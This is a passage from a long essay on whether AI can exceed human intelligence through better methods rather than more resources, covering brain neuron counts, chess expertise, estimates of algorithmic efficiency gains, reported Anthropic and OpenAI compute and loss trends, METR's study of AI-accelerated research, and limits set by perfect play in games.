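Chollet's later objection, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is harder to dismiss. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By that measure, a language model trained on trillions of words looks much less impressive than a person who does equally well after reading far less. Quality, as used so far, means how much a system achieves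 with a given amount of speed, memory and parallelism, regardless of how much data it learned from. A model could therefore have high quality and still do badly by Chollet's measure. His measure matters more where data are scarce, as they are for most tasks that nobody has designed for.

He built a test, now called ARC-AGI, around this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on the original version in December 2024, after training that included most of the public practice puzzles.

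On the harder second version, a program made of parts can still compete with small neural networks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 for each. Large language models score much higher, at far greater cost. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest. The combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which they say is better than either could do alone, so the hand-written parts evidently added something that the network hadn't learned.

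## What animal and human brains show

Before computers, brains were the only evidence that one mind could be better than another and not merely faster. In both monkeys and humans, a neuron, the cell that carries signals in the brain, needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. If all neurons run at about the same speed, speed can't explain why people prove theorems and monkeys don't.

That premise is only roughly true. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) cites a review in which Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke concluded that intelligence across species tracks two things best: the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the speed of signals along nerve fibres. Among people, a 2001 study of 900 Scots in their fifties by Ian Deary and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between intelligence and the time needed to choose between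 four buttons. But a quick choice may come from efficient processing as well as from fast signals.

Brains also differ in how many neurons they have, which is a difference in raw resources rather than quality. More neurons mean more parallelism, because neurons work at the same time, and more memory, because the connections between them store what a brain has learned.

### Neuron counts

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counts the cells in samples of it. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 11 times as much, but in rodents it weighs 35 times as much because the neurons also get bigger. At the primate ratio, a 1.5-kilogram brain should contain about 93 billion neurons, while a rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. The human brains in her data had that weight and contained 86 billion neurons on average.

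In this respect, the human brain is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. The rule fits the cortex less well, predicting 25 billion neurons when people have about 16 billion. A follow-up, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that the human ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate.

In the table below, the monkey figures come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, the ape figures from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the elephant figure from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

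| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.3 billion |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (estimate) |
| Gorilla | 33 billion (estimate) |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but some animals have more than people. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Unless that estimate is far too high, or pilot whales are much more intelligent than they appear, the organisation of the neurons must matter as well as their number.

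The well-known human figure is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from only four men, so the true male average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found an average of 67 billion, with an uncertainty range that extends down to 61 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original estimate. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with chimpanzees, because even 61 billion is more than twice the estimated number of neurons in a chimpanzee brain.

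### Brain size and test scores

Among people, brain size predicts ability only weakly. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Different ways of analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 in a large British health study.

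Correlations of this size account for only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores. On the usual IQ scale, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average (about a tenth larger in the British study) would score about four points higher on average.

Even this weak link can't be a simple effect of size. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If size had the same effect between the sexes as within them, men would score about six points higher on average, but the scores hardly differ. Cox and colleagues note that other properties of the brain may compensate for size.

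*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many considered the smartest person of his time. Von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person, apparently with a brain less than twice as large. Differences among people are probably the best biological evidence that minds with similar raw resources can perform very differently. They don't show how much of the difference in performance comes from how a brain is built and how much from what it has learned.

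### People and chimpanzees

The gap between people and chimpanzees is much wider. Yudkowsky thinks most of it comes from better mental organisation, although the human brain is also three to four times as large. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He argues that if enlarging the brain of an ape-like ancestor had been enough to produce a human one, evolution would have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did.

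He adds an argument from economics. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better organisation had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew, so the improvements in organisation must have made extra neurons more useful. In the same way, people may spend more on light once each lamp uses less electricity.

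Herculano-Houzel puts more weight on the number of neurons. By her rules, people have about three times as many as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Because neurons work in combination, she suggests ability may grow exponentially with their number, possibly with thresholds. Tripling the neurons in a large brain could then add much more ability than tripling those in a small one.

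*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's point about timing. Other primates may not get enough energy from their food to support more neurons, and human ancestors may have overcome this limit. In that case, brains couldn't have grown quickly, however useful the extra size was. Still, a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected, so a scaled-up primate brain could also be better organised.

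In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Language lets people share complex ideas, and each generation can improve on the tools of the last. Much of what now separates us from chimpanzees, such as physics and power stations, appeared long after the first humans. The first humans could presumably have learned physics, but there was nobody to teach them.

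An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports this view. They gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups solved about 68 per cent of the tasks about space, quantities and causes. On tasks that involved communicating with and learning from others, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. The children therefore led in the skills needed to absorb a culture. But many of the chimpanzees were much older than the children, and children later pull far ahead on the other tasks too.

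Human abilities such as algebra seem to require both a human brain and a human culture. Bostrom's examples of lower-quality minds included animals that fall short of human abilities even after intensive training by people. Yudkowsky makes the same point with imagined chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain but would probably still never understand linear algebra. A human brain alone does not seem to be enough either, since humans lived for a very long time without algebra. If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, there is no definite answer to how much of the gap between humans and other animals each one explains.

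### What each explanation predicts about AI

If differences in intelligence came from how brains are organised, an AI with a better design could surpass people on existing hardware. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the human design should be close to the best possible one, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If the differences came from the number of neurons, AI should improve mainly by getting bigger. Its advantage would then be raw resources that someone has to pay for, although a modest increase could be very valuable if it crossed a threshold.

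The cultural explanation leads to a forecast of more gradual progress. Vinding calls language and cumulative technology zero-to-one steps. A species can go from no physics to physics only once, and later improvements matter less. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a single AI will suddenly leave everyone else behind. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he adds that new machines come from a huge system of existing tools and that human ingenuity is one component of it. Even with a million times as many programmers, shortages of hardware and energy would soon slow progress.

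Yudkowsky accepts that our species has crossed some thresholds of this kind, but suspects that more remain. People pass on knowledge slowly through language, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He also considers the reply that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little may be worth more than any later improvement. The printing press is evidence against that reply, because it came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger gains than either.

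Language models complicate the cultural argument. They learn from human writing, so they begin with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. They have since solved open mathematical problems, so at least in mathematics they can go beyond what they inherited. If inherited knowledge were the main source of ability, one might expect them to stall once they had absorbed it.

Vinding also disputes the common view that all people are close to one another in intelligence and far below what is possible. In chess, an early beginner has a rating of about 300 and the best human has reached 2,882, while he cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible machine. On those figures, the gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play. But leading programs are already rated around 3,600 and still improving, so the estimate was probably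 too low. And because every champion was once a beginner, the wide human range also reflects practice.

### What chess masters do differently

Around 1940, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what that practice changes by asking chess grandmasters and weaker but experienced players to think aloud while they chose a move. Players in both groups examined only a few dozen moves in total, and the grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead. The main difference was that the grandmasters considered better moves.

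In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how strong players do this. They showed people a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost this advantage. He evidently relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than on a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that recognising these groups also brings good moves to mind, much as a chess network's policy picks out promising moves. They tested only one master, and later studies found that masters also remember random positions slightly better than weaker players.

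If strong chess players rely mainly on recognition, they should play almost as well with little time to calculate. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon examined exhibitions in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, and so had much less time per move than they did. He performed at a rating of about 2,650, only about 100 points below his usual level. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results in blitz games accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall skill.

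Calculation still matters. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and bigger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. Even blitz leaves a few seconds to look ahead, so a good blitz player may be good at fast calculation as well as recognition.

Newer research suggests that experts also plan further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a computer model of search to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person planned. More experienced players planned further, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app, and remembered positions more accurately. The estimates depend on the model being right, since nobody can observe planning directly. De Groot may have missed a similar effect because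 even his weaker players were experienced.

### From human expertise to AI

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) uses research on expertise to argue that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. Sotala holds that expertise consists of good mental representations, with which a person can recognise what matters in a situation and anticipate what will happen next. Novices have to reason through their options, and often do so badly because they don't know which facts are relevant.

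Sotala's revised version gives an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the fire seemed too hot and too quiet, and water had little effect on it. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. The lieutenant at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

Sotala argues that neural networks become capable in a similar way, by learning which few features of a situation matter. An AI could therefore outdo people by recognising patterns better or by simulating consequences more accurately. To show there is room for improvement, he cites the "superforecasters", the best participants in a forecasting contest. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. They also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified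 information, although most of the questions were outside their fields.

This supports the idea that better judgement can make up for less information. It is weaker evidence that an AI could acquire such judgement quickly in every field. Sotala notes that experts improve only when they get good feedback, which chess masters and weather forecasters get but intelligence analysts usually don't. An AI would have the same problem. Current systems also need far more practice than people. AlphaZero, for example, played tens of millions of games against itself to learn chess.

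### A general learner or a set of special parts

Researchers disagree about whether the brain is mainly one general learning system or a collection of parts that evolved for particular jobs. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that it is mainly a general learning system. It claims that evolution provided the learning machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn almost everything else.

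The essay's best evidence comes from ferrets. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That part developed cells like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Similarly, some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process mainly in their visual cortex. The essay also points out that genes can hold only limited information. The human genome has about 6 billion bits, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

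The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby take nearly the opposite view, describing the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". They think separate programs evolved for jobs such as recognising faces, finding food and watching for predators. Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns, and damage to a small area of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise most objects. The same functions appear in almost the same places in everyone's cortex.

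A general learner could produce that regular layout too, because signals from the eyes and ears arrive in the same places in every brain. But the ferret experiments show only that one sensory area can partly replace another, so they are weak evidence about language or planning. A small genome can also contain short instructions that strongly influence what a brain learns. The evidence best fits a mixture of a flexible cortex and evolved biases that direct its learning.

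People have studied mathematics for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have built a special part of the brain for algebra. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can invent computer science with brains "mostly adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans". Human success in both fields shows that a brain can become good at tasks that played no part in its evolution. This rules out the strictest modular view, in which every ability needs its own evolved program.

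The human ability to do mathematics doesn't prove that the brain has no specialised parts, because mathematics may reuse them. Babies and many animals can distinguish larger groups of objects from smaller ones. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene found that mathematicians thinking about advanced mathematical statements used brain areas involved in number and space, and not the usual language areas.

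It also doesn't prove that people can learn everything. Yudkowsky points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and there may be areas of mathematics that no human could grasp. Human abilities also come only partly from individual brains, since even exact counting depends on culture. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers, could match groups of objects they could see but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were.

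## How much recent AI progress came from better methods

People have become far better at mathematics over the past few thousand years with much the same brains, so nearly all of that improvement came from better methods and accumulated knowledge. The causes of AI progress are harder to separate, because companies have increased training compute and improved their methods at the same time. Researchers usually try to separate them by applying the compute equivalent to training. They estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance.

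### Calculating the gain

Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress at the research group Forethought, explains the calculation with numbers he made up. In the example from Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. A year later it trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations and better methods. It then works out what the better methods were worth:

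1. It measures how well the 2026 model performs.
2. It extends the curve that shows how the 2025 methods improve with compute, and finds that they would need 10^26 operations to perform as well.
3. It divides 10^26 by the 3 × 10^25 operations that the new model used, which gives a gain of about 3.3.

The new model is therefore as good as one trained with the old methods and ten times the 2025 model's compute. More compute contributed a factor of 3, and better methods contributed a factor of 3.3.

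The company could also use the 2026 methods to train a model with the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. In Davidson's example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, a 2.5-fold gain. Both calculations compare the same methods, but the gains differ because some methods help more when there is more compute. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation.

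### Estimates from outside the companies

Outsiders can't run these experiments on leading models, so they collect published results and estimate how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen over time.

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | recognising images, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
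| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.5 times |
| the same, with a correction by Whitfill | predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 2 times |
| Ho and colleagues | benchmark performance | about 6 times |

The first three yearly figures come from the totals of 44-fold for images and 22,000-fold for text that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the text estimate was about ten times too high, because researchers had tended to use the newer methods with more compute.

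In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on this scale falls about sixfold a year, which is both the most recent figure and the highest. Benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning, which probably explains some of the difference from the earlier text estimates.

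According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply, so we can use logarithms to compare their contributions. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, better methods account for about 53 per cent of the combined growth. If it only doubles each year, they account for 30 per cent.

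*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace that found a similar range. In areas including chess, Go, physics simulations and logic problems, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Grace called these figures optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure progress where it is fast.

It is unclear whether efficiency has been improving faster over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared the pace of progress before and after various years. Progress looked much faster from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, but the pace differed little before and after the other years. The method could also detect only large changes.

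### Claude models under 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed rare details of its training compute in an article by Kaplan that included the company's loss curve. According to 机器之心's Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

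Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than five times as much. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 125-fold in three years. These Claude models are far more capable than GPT-4, so better methods must account for most of the difference.

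Anthropic's figure covers only "most" of the year's models, however, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but it counts only the training of a single model, not the experiments that led to it. When a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, some of its ability also depends on the compute used to train the larger model. Nesov suspected that one of the Opus models had learned from Mythos in this way.

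The announcement also casts doubt on the outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks the true figure was several times lower. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If researchers overestimate recent models' compute, they underestimate how much the methods improved.

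McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Kaplan's statement may therefore apply more to Anthropic than to the whole industry. Neither published a calculation of how much of the company's progress came from methods and how much from compute. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

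### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's figures show a much more abrupt change. Cotra and Denain analysed the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same collection of the company's code. They fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On the second line, the loss fell as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old pace.

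This is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute, so the decline should slow even when compute grows steadily. But the trend is based on only 13 models, and other ways of fitting it give speedups of four to ten times.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that the faster fall is mostly delayed progress. This is a simpler explanation than OpenAI beginning to find better methods more quickly, which the faster fall doesn't by itself show. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It could then apply all of these improvements together and also use the extra computing power that had become available in the meantime. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at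 once.

The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is roughly twice the pace METR found before 2026, rather than seven times.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its loss never stalled for as long as OpenAI's. According to figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 between March 2023 and February 2025. From then until November 2026, it fell by another 0.042 among released models, or 0.054 including the company's best unreleased one. The two periods are almost equally long, so the speedup was modest, though there may have been a sharper one within 2026 that these totals don't show. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's,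 partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before.

The measurements may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the newer models had to predict longer pieces, their loss per piece would look too high, which would make the curve too flat in its early years and exaggerate the later break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

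Gw's explanation seems the most likely for a large part of the break. Better methods still deserve some credit under that explanation, since it includes two years of accumulated research. But more compute also lowers the loss, so we would need to know how much OpenAI used for each model to separate the effects of methods and compute.

### Methods that pay only at large scale

Even with complete figures for compute, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined which inventions were behind the 22,000-fold gain in predicting text. The researchers undid one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

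Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. With other inventions from the literature included, the paper could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

Much of the rest seems to come from methods that become more valuable as compute grows. When the experimenters trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both sets of results to the compute that researchers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

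The second such method was a better way of dividing compute between network size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger networks. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that networks and data should grow at the same rate. The two recipes differ little for small models but increasingly for larger ones.

At 2023's level of compute, the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in total. It attributes a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a factor of 3.7 to the better use of data, together 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. These figures are very long extrapolations, since the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The general finding is easier to trust than the exact figures, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers widened within the experiments.

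So a transformer might be worth a factor of 8 to someone with little compute and several hundred to a large company. The extra gain needed both the invention and the compute, so it is equally reasonable to credit either. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would have measured much slower progress in methods from then on, even if they had made the same discoveries. The paper suggests that the steady yearly gains in earlier estimates may partly reflect steady growth in compute, which for notable models was about fourfold a year.

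This weakens the claim that better methods and more compute contribute separately, but the methods still matter. If the extrapolation is right, an LSTM trained with 2023's compute would have been hundreds of times less efficient than a transformer.

### Research also uses compute

Researchers also need compute before the final training run, to test their ideas. Stockfish's developers needed tens of thousands of fast games to find out whether a small change helped, and language model developers similarly have to train many trial models. Finding efficient training methods may therefore take a great deal of compute that estimates of training compute don't include.

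METR examined this kind of research at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speedup.

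Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help competitors. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the published scores differently, replotting them as a single jump when the large Mythos model arrived, plus a milder speedup of 1.6 or 1.7 times. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted gave hiring as an important cause. nostalgebraist thinks the change is mainly the delayed effect of reinforcement learning.

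Even if Anthropic's research did become twice as fast, it isn't obvious how much of this was due to better or more numerous researchers, human or artificial, and how much to more experiments. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple formula for the pace of progress in methods:

pace ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour doubles and research compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If both double, the pace doubles. To double the pace through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

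*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this formula to reconsider the 80 per cent of the speedup that METR attributed to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas worth testing, so the company has a reason to give them more compute. If the price of compute stays constant, the formula implies that the most profitable response is to increase research compute in the same proportion as labour. AI then gets 55 per cent of the credit and research compute 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent this way attributes 44 per cent of the speedup to AI and 36 per cent to research compute, with the remaining 20 per cent still attributed to other causes.

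The price of compute is the weakest part of the argument. Extra chips may cost more, or the company may have to take them from training and serving customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI to deserve credit for the full 80 per cent. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that the formula prescribes at constant prices. Tadepalli finds this implausible for a company that constantly decides how to allocate its compute.

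One could also give labour an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.55, which would raise AI's share from 44 to 72 per cent. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which they presumably wouldn't do if compute contributed so little.

Still, he has no figures for Anthropic's research compute, and infers its growth from what a sensible company would do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But that total also covers training and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to research.

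Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI was producing more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra compute, and METR's 80 per cent could be right. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if research compute were scarce. AI would then still speed up research, but by considerably less.

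### The parameter r

Whether better methods depend on growing compute matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. AI systems might then improve their own methods faster and faster without any new hardware. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a parameter called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The parameter r measures how many times efficiency doubles each time research inputs double. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and ignore for now the compute that experiments need. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and later if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, times as much work as the last one, so the AI finishes it in about 80 per cent of the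 time the last one took. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, so it takes about a third longer.

The need to run experiments raises that threshold. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with fixed research compute multiplies the pace of progress by only 1.46, so r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. That threshold is probably too high, because better methods can also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

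Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's report counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, which holds that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while growth in training compute did not speed up. But the report doesn't test the more moderate view that fixed compute would limit research to several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks acceleration is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way".

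Methods that work better at large scale lower r, because they make past progress look less dependent on compute than it was. Davidson gives another invented example involving mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Suppose it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in training runs of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. A company that discovers it at the smaller scale and assesses it at the larger one will record a fourfold gain. If the company's compute had stayed the same, as these forecasts assume, it would have gained only 10 per cent.

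When r is close to 1, the correction can change the forecast. In Davidson's first example, the measured yearly gain was 3.3-fold, but only 2.5-fold at the old scale. If research inputs tripled that year, r would be 1.1 using the first figure and 0.83 using the second. The company would forecast accelerating progress if it used the first and slowing progress if it used the second.

Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small, because he thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months. If training compute triples in a year, it grows by only about 30 per cent in three months, so a new method benefits little from larger scale before the company measures it. At the next measurement the method is part of the baseline, so later growth in its value does not count as new progress. The mixture-of-experts example gives such a misleading result because compute grows 100,000-fold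 between the discovery and the measurement.

This deals well with methods that gain value after their discovery, but it is less clear that it deals with methods researchers would never have adopted at a smaller scale. If growing compute keeps making new ideas worthwhile, even monthly measurements will count those ideas in full, though the supply of them might shrink once compute stopped growing. Davidson himself raises the possibility that progress would be much slower without new methods that emerge only at new scales, in his article on METR's report.

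AI companies could measure part of the effect by training small models with their newest methods and comparing them with older models of the same size. Davidson has asked them to publish this kind of data.

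## Where better judgement stops helping

Better methods can't improve every result. No AI can beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe. Sometimes an opponent has too many resources, and sometimes the information needed for a good decision doesn't exist yet. For example, no doctor can know after a month how many patients will survive for five years.

### Perfect play

Tic-tac-toe has a best possible result because it is a finite game with no chance and no hidden information. In any such game for two players, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw, a theorem usually credited to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Minimax shows this by working backwards from the final positions and labelling every position, including the first, as a win, a loss or a draw. A player who always moves to the position with the best label plays perfectly, and no opponent can do better than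 the starting position's label allows.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved the same for draughts, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, after a computation begun in 1989. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had already been so close to perfect that even an infinitely intelligent player could hardly have had a better career. He lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years, and in a 1992 match he beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

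Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw. If they are right, a program's distance from perfection depends only on how often it would lose to a perfect opponent. Under the Elo formula, a program that lost one game in ten and drew the rest would be only 35 points behind, and one that lost half and drew the rest would be 191 points behind. Leading programs draw most of their games with each other, which suggests that the gap is fairly small. But two programs can also draw because they misjudge the same positions, and Stockfish still misjudges some, such as the fortress in its game against Leela. People are much further from perfect play. Magnus Carlsen is roughly 750 points behind the best programs, so he should score between one and two points in a hundred games against them.

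In Go, players measure such gaps in handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game. Professionals used to guess that they would need about three against a perfect opponent. One user of KataGo reports that on an ordinary computer it can give the best players three or four stones and still play them evenly. If that is right, the professionals were too optimistic, because KataGo is far from perfect. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program to find its weaknesses, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

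The value of better judgement depends on how much better the best choice is than the one people already make, and on whether anyone could identify it in advance. Some people argue that games understate the value of intelligence because the real world offers vastly more possible actions than a chessboard, and people choose among them about as well as a small child plays chess. That may be true of many tasks, but the number of options doesn't establish it. A lottery with a billion tickets offers far more choices than tic-tac-toe, yet it leaves no room for skill.

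### Playing without a queen

In chess, a large enough advantage in material can let a weak player beat a far better one. The blogger titotal, who estimated his chess rating at about 1,100, tested this against the chess engine Stockfish 14, which had one second per move. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. He removed some of Stockfish's pieces before the game began.

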